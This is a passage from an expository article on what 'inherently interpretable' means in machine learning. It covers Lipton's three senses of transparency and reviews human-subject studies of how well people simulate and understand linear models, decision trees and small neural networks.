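# What "inherently interpretable" means: simulatability, decomposability and algorithmic transparency

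## Where the phrase comes from and the models it is applied to

In machine learning, an *inherently interpretable* model is one that people are meant to understand by looking at the model itself, without a separate explanation of its predictions. Researchers give the label to short scoring formulas, lists of if-then rules and small decision trees, and usually withhold it from large neural networks. They agree much less on what the label means. Inherent interpretability matters most where a prediction feeds into a decision about a person, such as a diagnosis or a bail ruling, because someone may have to justify or contest the prediction.

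A *model* is a function that turns measurements into a prediction. Each measurement, such as a patient's age or blood pressure, is a *feature*. The model's *parameters* are the numbers inside the function that are set during training. Most of the debate over interpretability concerns supervised learning, in which a training procedure uses past cases with known outcomes to choose parameters that bring the model's predictions close to those outcomes.

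### Four models in miniature

A *linear model* multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results, plus a constant. Tibshirani (1996), in *Regression Shrinkage and Selection via the Lasso*, fitted one to predict the logarithm of prostate-specific antigen, a protein that doctors measure in the blood, from eight clinical features of men about to have surgery for prostate cancer. Tibshirani rescaled every feature so that 0 stood for the average patient and 1 for one standard deviation above that, which makes the weights comparable. The paper also introduced the *lasso*, a way of fitting linear models that sets many weights to zero, and applied it to the same patients.

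| Feature | Weight in the ordinary linear model | Weight in the lasso model |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer volume (log) | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| Seminal vesicle invasion | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Prostate weight (log) | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| Benign enlargement (log) | 0.16 | 0 |
| Age | −0.15 | 0 |
| Capsular penetration (log) | −0.15 | 0 |
| Percentage of Gleason scores 4 or 5 (tumour grade) | 0.13 | 0 |
| Gleason score | 0.03 | 0 |

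Both models add a constant of 2.48. For a man one standard deviation above average in cancer volume and average in everything else, the ordinary model predicts 2.48 + 0.69 = 3.17 and the lasso model 2.48 + 0.56 = 3.04.

Ordinary fitting picks the weights that make the sum of squared errors as small as possible. The lasso does the same under a budget:

$$\min_{\alpha,\beta}\ \sum_i \Big(y_i-\alpha-\sum_j \beta_j x_{ij}\Big)^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_j |\beta_j| \le t$$

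Here $y_i$ is the outcome for patient $i$, $x_{ij}$ is that patient's value on feature $j$, $\beta_j$ is the feature's weight, $\alpha$ is the constant and $t$ is the budget. The absolute values of the ordinary weights in the table add up to 1.86. Tibshirani set the budget at 44% of that total to keep the estimated prediction error low.

The zeros come from the shape of the constraint. With two weights, the permitted pairs form a square whose corners lie on the axes, where one of the weights is zero. The best permitted pair is often at a corner. Ridge regression, an older method, limits the sum of the squared weights instead, so its permitted pairs form a disc, which has no corners, and the weights shrink but rarely reach zero. Tibshirani's abstract concludes directly from the zeros that the lasso "gives interpretable models".

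A *decision tree* makes a prediction through a sequence of tests. The American Mathematical Society's *How to Grow and Prune a Classification Tree* builds one from 150 irises of three species, each with four measurements. If the petal is at most 2.45 cm long, the tree predicts *Iris setosa*. Otherwise, it predicts *versicolor* if the petal is at most 1.75 cm wide and *virginica* if it is wider. These two tests misclassify 4% of the flowers. To find them, the training procedure tries every cut-off on every feature, keeps the one that best separates the species, and repeats the search within each resulting group. The article also describes how the method's inventors started from 19 variables on 215 heart-attack patients and ended with three questions, about blood pressure, age and an abnormally fast heart rhythm. Their test identified patients at risk of dying within 30 days more accurately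 than any other then known.

A *neural network* feeds weighted sums into further weighted sums, with a simple non-linear step in between. An invented example with two features and six weights is enough to show the difference:

$$h_1=\max(0,\ x_1-x_2), \qquad h_2=\max(0,\ x_1+x_2), \qquad \text{output}=h_2-2h_1$$

With $x_1=0$ and $x_2=1$, the output is 1, and raising $x_1$ to 1 increases it to 2. With $x_1=1$ and $x_2=0$, the output is −1, and raising $x_1$ to 2 decreases it to −2. Adding 1 to $x_1$ raises the output in the first case and lowers it in the second, so no single weight gives the effect of $x_1$. A person can still calculate this network's output by hand, but *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2019), a review of roughly 400 contributions, describes deep neural networks with hundreds of layers and millions of parameters.

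### Understandable in itself, or explained afterwards

Researchers respond to such networks in two ways. One is to use a model that people can understand directly, a property called *transparency*. The other is to keep the opaque model and use a separate method to explain its output after training. These *post-hoc explanations* include verbal summaries, similar past cases, and heat maps showing which parts of an image most affect the result.

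Whether a formula counts as inherently interpretable depends as much on how it is used as on its type. LIME, a popular post-hoc method, takes one prediction of an opaque model, observes how the model responds to slightly altered inputs, and fits a small linear model to those responses. According to *S-LIME* (2021), the lasso is often the default tool for fitting that linear model. The three-weight formula in Tibshirani's example computes the prediction itself, whereas the same kind of formula in LIME only approximates another model near a single input, and the approximation can be wrong.

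That possibility is central to the best-known argument for inherently interpretable models. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that a perfectly faithful explanation would equal the original model, making the original redundant. Any explanation that differs from the model must therefore be wrong in some cases. For example, an explanation that agrees with the model on 90% of predictions is wrong about the other 10%.

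A model can also match another's outputs but compute them quite differently. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again after release. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race mattered in it, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But age and criminal history correlate with race, so the linear model could put weight on race even if COMPAS never uses it. Rudin shows that ProPublica's model could not settle whether COMPAS depends on race, but does not establish that COMPAS ignores it.

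Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, notes in favor of post-hoc explanation that it lets people keep an accurate opaque model. He adds that human decisions are interpretable only in this way, if at all, because people give reasons afterwards, through a process that may differ from the one that produced the decision. Rudin answers that the accuracy gain is often illusory, since simple and complex models frequently perform about equally well on tables of meaningful features. This reply is limited in scope, and Rudin grants that deep learning brought major gains in computer vision.

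### Complicated models and secret ones

An opaque model is usually called a "black box", which Rudin says can mean either a function too complicated for any human to comprehend or one that its owner keeps secret. Some models are both. Outsiders at least know which features a complicated but public model uses and can study its parts, while they may not even be able to submit test cases to a simple but secret one.

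Rudin places COMPAS in the second group. Its documentation suggests that it would be an interpretable model if the company published it. A public alternative already exists, produced by CORELS, an algorithm that searches for the best short list of if-then rules. This model predicts arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. On data from Broward County, Florida, its error rates were similar to those of COMPAS.

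COMPAS, however, takes more than 130 inputs, and Rudin uses it elsewhere in the same paper to illustrate the dangers of "overly complicated" models. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, more than half of completed surveys will contain an error (about 73% for 130 independent entries). The tool is therefore too complicated to fill in reliably, but it would count as interpretable if it were published. These judgements are consistent only if a model can be interpretable without being short.

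Publishing a model ends its secrecy but does not make it less complex. The harder problem, on which researchers disagree, is what a person must be able to understand about the model once all of it is public.

### Lipton's objection

Zachary Lipton raised that problem three years before Rudin's paper, as a doctoral student at the University of California, San Diego. *The Myth of Model Interpretability*, his 2015 post on the data-science site KDnuggets, criticized the common contrast between black-box neural networks and interpretable logistic regression, a linear model that converts a weighted sum of its inputs into a probability.

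Lipton imagined a linear model predicting diabetes. With a handful of features, the main reasons for a prediction fit in one sentence, such as that high sugar intake and body mass index raised the risk and frequent exercise lowered it. With a million features, as can happen in genomics, so many may each contribute a little that naming the top few misdescribes the model. The weights can also be misleading. If blood glucose, a far better predictor, is added, weight shifts to it from sugar intake, and a feature that ought to raise the risk may even end up with a negative weight. Linear models also often need heavily processed inputs to compete with neural networks, which can work on nearly raw data. Lipton wondered whether the real choice was between simple models with uninterpretable features and uninterpretable models with simple features.

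In the 2016 paper, Lipton extended these doubts to the field, complaining that many papers "proclaim interpretability axiomatically", calling a model interpretable without defining the word. Either everyone shares an unwritten definition, or the term is ill-defined and claims that use it only appear scientific. Lipton concluded the latter from the variety of motives and methods in the literature, though the paper gives examples and no count. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues, with a far larger sample, likewise found many papers claiming to have achieved interpretability but no common understanding of the term. The habit persists in *High-Dimensional Data with Measurement Error* (2026), which credits the lasso with "sparse, interpretable models" because it sets weights to zero, much as Tibshirani did thirty years earlier.

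Lipton wanted to replace the word "interpretability" with more specific terms, and he began by asking why anyone wants it. Accuracy can be measured from predictions and true outcomes alone, so someone who also asks for an interpretation must want something those measures leave out, perhaps fairness, a clue about causes, or confidence that the model will hold up in new conditions. One of his examples is a model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals had treated those patients more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed urgent care would have withheld the treatment that had lowered their risk.

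Lipton then splits transparency into three senses. A model has *simulatability* if a person can work out its output for a given input in reasonable time, or keep the whole model in mind at once. It has *decomposability* if each of its inputs, parameters and calculations has a meaning a person can state. A training procedure has *algorithmic transparency* if people understand how it behaves, for example whether it converges and whether its solution is unique.

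Whether linear models are interpretable and deep networks are not depends on which sense of the word is meant. Lipton accepts the claim for algorithmic transparency. For simulatability and decomposability, the answer depends on the particular model, since a linear model can have too many features to work through, or features too heavily processed to mean anything. Lipton therefore denies that linear models, rule lists or decision trees are interpretable just because of their type, and asks that anyone who calls a model interpretable specify the sense they mean. Writers who favour the usual labels partly agree. *S-LIME*, for example, notes that a tree with hundreds of leaves can be hard to understand even though it is "interpretable by design".

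Barredo Arrieta and colleagues adopted the three senses but ordered them so that every simulatable model is also decomposable and every decomposable model is also algorithmically transparent. Lipton's paper has no such ordering. One reason to doubt it is that a person can work through the six-weight network above in a minute, yet training a network of that form can produce different final weights depending on the initial ones.

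### Rival words

Some other names for the same family of ideas are older. *Comprehensible* goes back at least to the 1980s, when, as Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues recount in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, the AI researcher Donald Michie proposed judging machine learning by both its predictive accuracy and the comprehensibility of what it learned. Later definitions kept only accuracy because it was easier to measure. Kodratoff (1994), in *The Comprehensibility Manifesto*, reported that the users of every industrial application had demanded comprehensible results, but admitted that "we do not understand comprehensibility!" Lipton made the same complaint two decades later. Muggleton and colleagues eventually proposed measuring comprehensibility as the average accuracy with which people classify new cases after briefly studying a learned program and then putting it away.

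The meaning of *intelligible* varies more. Lipton connects the term with decomposability, and Barredo Arrieta and colleagues do too at one point. But their glossary defines it as understanding what a model does with no need to explain its internal structure, which is nearly the opposite.

*White-box* is a common label for whole families of models. Bibal (2016), in *Introduction to Interpretability in Machine Learning*, uses it for decision trees and rule lists, but notes that a very simple support vector machine, though normally classed as a black box, might be easier to interpret than a very complex tree.

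The loosest usage appears in *A Systematic Literature Review of Explainable AI for Software Engineering* (2023), which treats "inherently interpretable", "intrinsically interpretable" and "self-explaining" as synonyms and extends them to models that output an explanation alongside each prediction. One of its examples is the attention map, which shows how strongly a neural network weights different parts of its input, so even a large neural network can qualify. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, regard the label as "merely a claim that needs to be verified". Their warning example is attention, which researchers had called inherently interpretable before later studies cast doubt on whether the weights reflect how the network reaches its output.

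From here on, *inherently interpretable* refers to the label researchers give a model, and *transparency* refers to the general property of having workings a person can understand. Simulatability, decomposability and algorithmic transparency are forms of transparency, but post-hoc explanation is not. "Comprehensible", "intelligible" and "white-box" appear only where a work under discussion uses them.

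## Simulatability: whether a person can work through the model

Tibshirani's lasso model for prostate cancer fits on one line, so a reader can keep the whole model in mind. A reader can also calculate the prediction for one patient, or expect a high prediction for a patient with a very large tumour without doing any arithmetic. Researchers use *simulatability* for all three abilities, and a model may allow one without the others.

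Lipton defines a simulatable model as one that a person can take in as a whole and use to calculate an output in reasonable time. He uses the calculation to explain what taking in the model means, but a person may be able to do the calculation without being able to take in the whole model. For example, a decision tree can have thousands of nodes while any one prediction uses a dozen. Lipton therefore allows for two subtypes of simulatability, one based on the size of the model and the other on the work needed for a single prediction.

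Experimenters mostly measure the third ability, which they call *forward simulation*. A participant sees an input, usually with some account of the model, and predicts the model's output without seeing it. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) uses the share of correct answers over 20 such trials as its main measure. The reasoning is that if background knowledge and visual intuition don't help with the task, people who beat chance must have understood something about the rule. Formal work has a stricter counterpart called inference equivariance.

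This procedure does not require a model that a person could calculate. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026), which concerns a neural network that recognises birds, defines simulatability as the percentage of trials in which a participant who has seen an explanation picks the same class as the network, whether or not that class is correct. Someone who knows birds well can score badly by naming the correct species when the network has made a mistake. The word now describes an explanation and its reader, and a network that nobody could work through by hand can score well on this measure.

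### How long, and with what tools

Lipton admits that "reasonable" time is subjective, but thinks the limits of human cognition keep the disagreement within several orders of magnitude. That is still a wide range, since a minute and a week are only four orders of magnitude apart.

Some arithmetic shows what is at stake. A linear model with 500 non-zero weights needs 500 multiplications for one prediction, and 500 additions to sum the results and the constant. Compare a neural network with five inputs, one hidden layer of three units and a single output. Each hidden unit has five weights and a constant, and the output has three weights and a constant, so the number of parameters is

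$$3\times(5+1)+(3+1)=22$$

One prediction from this network takes 18 multiplications, 18 additions and three comparisons with zero. Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) assume in *Rules or Weights?* that a mental calculation to two significant figures takes about two seconds. At that rate, a person would need a little over a minute to work through the network and more than half an hour to work through the linear model.

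Mistakes are a bigger problem than time. A careful person who makes a mistake in one step out of a hundred would get through the network's 39 steps without error about two times in three, and through the linear model's 1,000 steps about four times in 100,000. So a model's type does not determine whether a person can simulate it. The usual ranking of linear models above neural networks holds only for typical sizes, because the linear models people publish for use by hand are short and the neural networks companies deploy are enormous.

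Lipton does not say whether the person may use paper. Paper makes a large difference to taking in the whole model at once, because the limit there is memory. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) cites George Miller's 1956 argument that people can hold about seven items in working memory. The lasso model above, with three feature names and four numbers, just fits. Tibshirani's ordinary linear model, with eight names and nine numbers, does not. However, a familiar group can count as one item. The letters CIAFBINSA are hard to remember until one sees CIA, FBI and NSA in them. A urologist may therefore be able to hold a model that a layperson cannot. With a sheet of paper, both can work through either model in a few minutes.

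A person with a calculator can work through a larger model, and a person with a computer can run even a deep network, so the test has to limit which tools are allowed or it excludes nothing. Experimenters have not been strict about this limit. *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (Slack, Friedler and colleagues, 2019) defines simulatability as a person's ability to run a model without a computer and get the correct output. Yet the study's worksheet for logistic regression told participants that they could type the last step, 1 / (1 + 2.7^(−total)), into Google's search bar. Participants could have skipped that step, because they only had to say whether the result reached 0.5, which it does exactly when the total is zero or more.

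Testing whether people can work through a model in "reasonable time" requires at least recording time as well as accuracy, and some recent experiments do both. *ReShap* (2026), for example, showed 50 participants situations from the video game Ms. Pac-Man next to a decision tree that plays it, and measured how accurately and how quickly they inferred the tree's next move.

### What people do with a small model in front of them

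Rawshan and colleagues provide some of the best recent evidence on how people simulate models. They trained a neural network to judge either the quality of wines or the edibility of mushrooms from six measurements, and gave participants a small model that approximated it: a decision tree two or three tests deep, a linear formula with three or six non-zero weights, or a mixture of the two. Participants then predicted the network's judgments, sometimes with the small model in view and sometimes from memory. The small models agreed with the network on 90% of the cases, so following them perfectly would give a score of 90%, compared with 50% for guessing.

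The study had 340 participants. Another 300 recruits failed a simple comprehension check and took no further part. The results therefore describe roughly the half of an online panel that passed, which limits what they show about whether people in general can simulate such models.

With the tree in view, participants correctly predicted 79% of the mushroom verdicts and 75% of the wine verdicts. From memory, they predicted 64% of each. Participants given the linear formula did about as well from memory as with the formula in front of them. On the wines, they predicted 72% from memory, clearly better than the 64% for people recalling a tree. On the mushrooms, however, they predicted only 66% with the formula in view, well below the 79% for the visible tree. A tree is easy to follow but hard to remember, so it can do better than a linear formula on the step-by-step test and worse on the whole-model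 test, though the results also depend on the data. The larger trees and formulas were not significantly harder than the smaller ones, but the range of sizes was narrow.

In an earlier round, Rawshan and colleagues had asked 24 students to think aloud. With the tree, the students traced the path from the top, one test at a time, much as the computer does. With the formula, they took shortcuts. Some multiplied roughly, and only for the features with the largest effects. Others ignored the sizes of the weights, remembered whether each was positive or negative, and judged from a bar on the screen whether a value was high or low. One student said that "the exact math involved is too complicated for me" when the total came out near zero.

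The shortcuts can be more accurate than the arithmetic. Rawshan and colleagues used a computer model of their participants' reasoning to estimate how each strategy would perform. On the wines, rough multiplication gave the right answer 48% of the time, no better than a coin toss, while going by signs and bars gave it 73% of the time. On the mushrooms, where the numbers were smaller and easier to multiply, multiplication did better, with 63% against 53%. These estimates come from a simulation fitted to people's answers, so they are weaker evidence than the answers themselves. They suggest that many people who "simulate" a linear model never carry out its calculation, even when it has only six terms.

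Participants had far more trouble when they had to change one feature to reverse the network's verdict. On the wines, 44% of attempts succeeded with the formula and 27% with the tree. Some attempts failed because the small models' decision boundaries differed from the network's. Still, someone contesting a decision usually wants to know what would have changed it, and being able to reproduce the decision is not enough to show them.

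### Making people carry out every step

Slack and colleagues had earlier tested the step-by-step version more directly by giving participants the actual model, with blanks to fill in for its calculations. They recruited 1,000 people online and analysed the answers of the 930 who passed an attention check and said they had tried. Each participant saw a decision tree, a logistic regression and a small neural network, in random order. The tree appeared as a diagram, and the other two as worksheets with one line for each multiplication. The network's worksheet had a page for each layer.

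For every model, participants first worked out the yes-or-no answer for a given input, then gave the answer for an input with one feature changed slightly. For the second question, they could see their earlier figures but had no blanks for new ones, and they spent much less time on it, so most were probably anticipating the answer instead of recalculating it.

| Model | Correct on the original input | Correct after the change | Correct on both |
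|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 717 (77%) | 719 (77%) | 594 (64%) |
| Logistic regression | 592 (64%) | 579 (62%) | 425 (46%) |
| Small neural network | 556 (60%) | 499 (54%) | 337 (36%) |

Guessing would give 50% correct in each of the first two columns. If everyone who couldn't follow the tree guessed, 77% correct means that only about 54% of participants could follow it. The same correction gives 27% for the logistic regression and 20% for the network. These figures are low for models that textbooks present as interpretable, even though Slack and colleagues required participants to have at least a high-school education.

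Slack and colleagues conclude that trees and logistic regression are interpretable in their sense and that neural networks are not. The first column only partly supports this. Participants simulated the network more often than chance, and the difference between 592 and 556 was not statistically significant. A small network only adds more lines of the same arithmetic to the worksheet. The two models differ in the second column, where the 499 correct answers for the network are indistinguishable from guessing. People could carry out the network's steps about as well as those of the logistic regression, but they did not learn from those steps how the network would respond to a change.

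The printed example of the network's worksheet shows what they would have had to notice. (Slack and colleagues describe one hidden layer of three units, but this worksheet has two.) The inputs are a = −85 and b = −17, the answer is no, and the question is what happens if a falls to −89. In the original calculation, the three units of the second layer came out at −0.83, −221 and −85, and because these are all below zero, each unit passed on a zero. The −0.83 cannot change, because every weight leading into that unit is zero, and lowering a pushes the other two further down. The answer therefore stays no, and a person can see this without new arithmetic, though filling in the blanks correctly gives little practice at seeing it.

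Slack and colleagues also wanted a number that would predict difficulty for any type of model, and they chose the count of operations a computer performs for one prediction. At each node of a tree, the computer looks up a value, checks whether it has reached a leaf, and if not, decides which branch to take. In their example, one input reaches its leaf after five tests and takes 17 operations, while another passes through ten tests of the same tree and takes 32. Both counts equal 3*d* + 2, where *d* is the number of tests. Two people judged by the same tree can therefore face quite different amounts of work in checking their results, whereas a logistic regression or a network of this kind requires the same number of operations for every input.

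As the number of operations rose, participants took longer with all the models, and some took over half an hour on the largest networks. Only trees showed a clear drop in accuracy as the number rose. Participants consistently failed on the largest networks, and Slack and colleagues thought this suggested a ceiling of around 100 operations. But no tree or logistic regression in the study required that many, so the failures may reflect the length of the calculation or something particular to networks.

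The study's conclusions are limited because its data were synthetic. The features had names like a and b, and the patterns were simple enough for every model to classify all the test cases correctly. Nobody could answer from background knowledge, so the experiment cleanly tested whether people could work through the model. However, these conditions differ from the cases where simulation is worth doing. Slack and colleagues imagine a defence attorney checking whether a client's risk score is correct. The attorney would be looking at age and previous arrests, and might catch a misplaced minus sign because the result made no sense, or overlook one because the result was what they expected. The researchers also dropped a dataset with ten features after trials in which people took too long, so the largest models in the study had five features, compared with more than 130 inputs in the COMPAS questionnaire.

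### Some steps are harder than others

In a count of operations, 0 × 206.54 and −2.42 × −85 are equal work, although the second is harder for a person. Two other groups of researchers have tried to find out which parts of a model make it hard to work through.

Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas*, put questions about randomly generated formulas to 334 people. One question gave the formula

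$$\frac{5x_1+1}{\cos(x_2-3.14)}$$

and asked which of four numbers was closest to its value when $x_1=8$ and $x_2=6.28$. The top is 41. The bottom is the cosine of 3.14, and anyone who remembers that this is almost exactly −1 can choose −41 at once. Anyone who does not remember is stuck, however much time they have.

From the answers, the researchers fitted a linear model that predicts how well people cope with a formula:

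$$\text{score}=79.1-0.2\,\ell-0.5\,n-3.4\,s-4.5\,c$$

Here $\ell$ is the length of the formula, counting every variable, constant and operation, and $n$ is the number of operations. $s$ is the number of operations beyond ordinary arithmetic, such as sines and cosines, and $c$ is the number of times one of these sits directly inside another. Adding a variable to a sum adds two symbols, one of them an operation, and lowers the score by 0.9 points. Putting a cosine around an existing sine lowers it by 8.6, as much as nine or ten extra terms.

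This formula is a rough guide, since it rests on 73 averaged data points and leaves nearly half of the variation unexplained. The score also mixes questions about outputs with questions about a formula's general behaviour, and weights correct answers by how confident people were. The respondents came largely from universities and a mathematics forum, so the general public would probably find cosines harder still. But the result is evidence against the common practice of measuring simulatability by length alone. It may also be relevant to neural networks, which nest non-linear steps inside one another. However, the survey did not include their usual non-linear step, replacing negative numbers with zero, which is much easier to do in one's head than a cosine.

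Lage and colleagues studied *decision sets*, collections of if-then rules that a reader can scan in any order. To keep participants from relying on background knowledge, they invented aliens with dietary preferences and illnesses, and wrote rules that recommended a meal or a medicine for each one. Of 900 recruits, 367 did well enough on practice questions to be included in the analysis, so the results probably make the task look easier than it is.

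Each extra rule added about one second to the time for a correct answer. Each extra concept, meaning a combination of conditions that other rules then relied on, added about six seconds. Participants took 8 to 13 seconds longer when such a concept was named once and referred to afterwards than when its conditions were written out in full wherever they applied, perhaps because they had to jump back and forth. The researchers had expected naming to save time, as it does in programming. None of these changes significantly affected accuracy. Lage and colleagues had told participants to put accuracy before speed, so they apparently took as long as they needed. In a job with a fixed time per case, the same difficulty might well lead to errors.

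The layout matters too. A decision table lists combinations of conditions next to their outcomes, and any small tree or set of rules can be rewritten as a table that makes the same predictions. According to Lage and colleagues, Huysmans and co-authors found in 2011 that people working on credit scoring preferred decision tables and answered more accurately with them than with the other classifiers. A 1992 study had found that people preferred trees to tables when the subject was games. If two versions of the same function can differ in this way, simulatability depends partly on how the model is written down, and a claim that a model is simulatable ought to include the form in which people saw it.

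### Predicting a model without seeing it

People can sometimes predict a model's behavior without knowing anything about how it works. Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026), in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, showed 1,250 participants a feed of political posts ranked by one of 25 algorithms. Participants weren't told the ranking criteria. They practised with feedback, then predicted which of two new posts the algorithm would rank higher.

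Some of the algorithms were trivial, such as sorting by date or by the number of likes. Others used large neural networks to rate how toxic, how factual or how well written a post was. Popowski and colleagues predicted that people would succeed when an algorithm used a concept that comes readily to mind, forms a single idea, and is applied much as the person would apply it. Participants were right 85% of the time on the algorithms that met all three conditions and 54% on the rest, where guessing would give 50%. The predictable group included the toxicity and writing-quality rankings, even though nobody could step through the networks behind them. Another algorithm ranked posts by counting words like "I" and "we", which takes only simple addition, but participants did little better than chance on it because it did not occur to them that anyone would rank posts that way.

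So a person may be able to predict a model's output without being able to calculate it, and may fail to predict even a model that a child could calculate. In the latter case, almost anyone could have applied the rule if the researchers had told participants that the algorithm counts first-person pronouns. The experiment shows that the rule is hard to discover, which doesn't make the model any less simulatable in Lipton's sense. The third condition is also nearly true by definition, since a person who has the right concept and applies it the way the algorithm does can hardly fail to predict the output. The finding that neural networks can meet that condition at all is more informative.

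Participants also described in their own words how they thought the algorithm worked. Those who described it exactly were right 97.5% of the time. But 8% of all participants scored 80% or more with a description that had little or nothing to do with the real rule. Many who faced the ranking by likes, for instance, mentioned retweets and views, which tend to rise along with likes. They would have been wrong about a post with many views and few likes. This weakens the assumption that someone who predicts a model well must understand it, at least for material as familiar as social media, where different plausible rules can give similar predictions. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* avoids the problem by choosing a task where participants have no prior knowledge to rely on, though the task is further from ordinary use.

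### What people gain from being able to simulate

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 participants. Contrary to what one would expect, the experiments mostly did not show that people who can simulate a model are better at relying on it when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong.

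In the first, 1,250 people estimated the prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side with help from a linear model. The model used either eight features or only two, the number of bathrooms and the floor area. Some participants saw the model's weights, and others saw only its predictions. This made four groups, and a fifth group had no model. Everyone saw all eight features of each apartment, and on ordinary apartments the two models' predictions were the same after rounding to the nearest $100,000. Any difference between the four groups therefore came from how the researchers presented the model.

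For each apartment, participants first guessed what the model would predict, then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the price. The gap between their guess and the prediction measured how well they could simulate the model. As expected, people who could see the two-feature formula came closest. People who could see the eight-feature formula did worst, behind even those who had seen no weights and had only watched the model make predictions for ten examples. Showing people the weights of a linear model can therefore make them worse at predicting its output, at least when there are eight weights and people aren't asked to calculate the answer exactly.

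Participants who were better at simulating the model did not make better use of it. On ordinary apartments, the model was more accurate than the participants, so they would have done best to repeat its predictions. Those who saw the two-feature formula said they trusted the model somewhat more than those who had the eight-feature model with its weights hidden, but they strayed just as far from its predictions.

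The researchers then showed everyone an invented apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The two-feature formula adds $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, so the two extra bathrooms raise the predicted price by $700,000, almost as much as the entire floor area does. The prediction is far too high. People who could see the weights corrected it less than people who could not, even though the weights showed the cause of the error. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices closer to the American average, gave the same results.

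In the third experiment, 1,000 people wrote down their own estimates for all the apartments before they learned that there was a model. This allowed the researchers to measure how far each person moved towards the model's advice:

$$\text{weight of advice}=\frac{|\text{final estimate}-\text{first estimate}|}{|\text{model's prediction}-\text{first estimate}|}$$

A value of 1 means the person adopted the prediction, and 0 means they ignored it. The visible two-feature model again had no advantage over the hidden eight-feature one. But this time people who saw the weights corrected the large error as well as everyone else.

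Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues saw two possible reasons. People who had to think about an apartment before seeing the model may have noticed the apartment's odd layout, which others missed because they were focused on the numbers on the screen. Alternatively, the guessing task may have caused the harm in the first two experiments. Someone who simulates the model well writes down a price that is far too high, which may then raise their own estimate.

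The fourth experiment, with 800 people, distinguished between these explanations. The researchers dropped the guessing task and used only the two-feature model. Half of the participants saw a message in red that pointed out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the message, people who saw the weights again corrected the error less than people who did not, so the guessing task cannot have been the whole cause. With the message, both groups corrected it more, and the difference between them was no longer significant.

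The researchers read this as support for information overload. The result is consistent with that explanation but doesn't prove it. A formula with two weights is not much information, and a message that tells people what to look for should help them no matter why they missed it. Another possible explanation is that a price seems more justified when people can see how it was calculated. For a second invented apartment, with three bathrooms in 350 square feet, the remaining difference was also not far from significance (p = 0.10), so the message may have reduced the harm without removing it.

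Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, looked for a benefit in a different task. Their 796 participants saw explanations of two models that predicted Airbnb listing prices and had to pick the more accurate model. Each explanation was a bar chart of the 1 to 19 most important features. The number of features made no detectable difference. People who saw the weights of a lasso model chose correctly 54% of the time, and people who saw random bars, as a kind of placebo, did so 55% of the time. Dinu and colleagues therefore question whether simulatability is a good stand-in for interpretability. Their evidence is indirect, because they varied the number of features displayed rather than the number the model used, and they didn't ask participants to predict an output. But it adds to the doubt that a short, readable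 model helps people judge how good the model is.

These experiments involved laypeople who spent a minute or so on each case, so they don't settle the question for other uses. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues point out that field workers who have to apply a rule themselves need one they can simulate, and the visible two-feature model was the best for that. Seeing the weights also helped the researchers. They knew which apartments the model would misprice because they had noticed its weight for bathrooms, and they didn't need to simulate the model to see this.

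## Decomposability: whether each part of the model has a meaning

Lipton calls a model decomposable if every input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. A test in a decision tree might pick out all patients with a diastolic blood pressure over 150, for example, and a weight in a linear model might express how strongly a feature is associated with the outcome. A reader can understand the bathroom weight in Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' apartment model without working through the rest of the formula.

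### Inputs, parameters and calculations

An input fails this requirement if nobody can say what it measures. Suppose a bank publishes a short credit formula in which one feature is called V14, or is a fixed mixture of forty account statistics. An applicant can look up the feature's weight and multiply, but still cannot tell what in their finances lowered their score. Lipton therefore does not count models with anonymous or highly engineered features as decomposable, however simple the formula.

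A parameter can fail even if the input is familiar. Take an invented risk score:

$$\text{score}=0.10\times\text{age}-0.001\times\text{age}^2$$

The first weight, 0.10, is not the effect of one more year with everything else held the same, because the square of a person's age changes whenever their age does. One more year adds about 0.04 at age 30, adds almost nothing at 50, and subtracts about 0.04 at 70. Neither weight means anything alone, but together they give a curve that is easy to describe: it rises until age 50 and then falls. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless gives decomposability as the main kind of interpretability that polynomial regression offers, just as it does for ordinary linear models. It assigns the label by type of model, which is the practice Lipton objected to.

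The weights of a logistic regression have a meaning, but they are measured in log-odds, which few people think in. Dervovic, Lécué and colleagues (2024), in *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?*, give the example of a weight of 1.61, the natural logarithm of 5. With this weight, one more unit of the feature multiplies the odds of the bad outcome by five. If Alice's risk is 10%, her odds rise from 1/9 to 5/9, which is a risk of 36%. If Bob's risk is 25%, his odds rise from 1/3 to 5/3, which is a risk of 62.5%. With a cut-off of 50% for "high risk", the same one-unit increase reclassifies Bob but not Alice.

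In a study with 36 participants, Dervovic and colleagues found that even skilled people could not reliably reproduce the output of small logistic models from the weights. They propose replacing the S-shaped conversion from score to probability with a straight line that stops at 0 and 1. The weight then changes the probability by 1.61 / (2 × 2.60) = 0.31, or 31 percentage points, for both Alice and Bob. Participants did much better with these weights. However, the straight line also changes the predictions, and Alice's goes from 36% to 41%.

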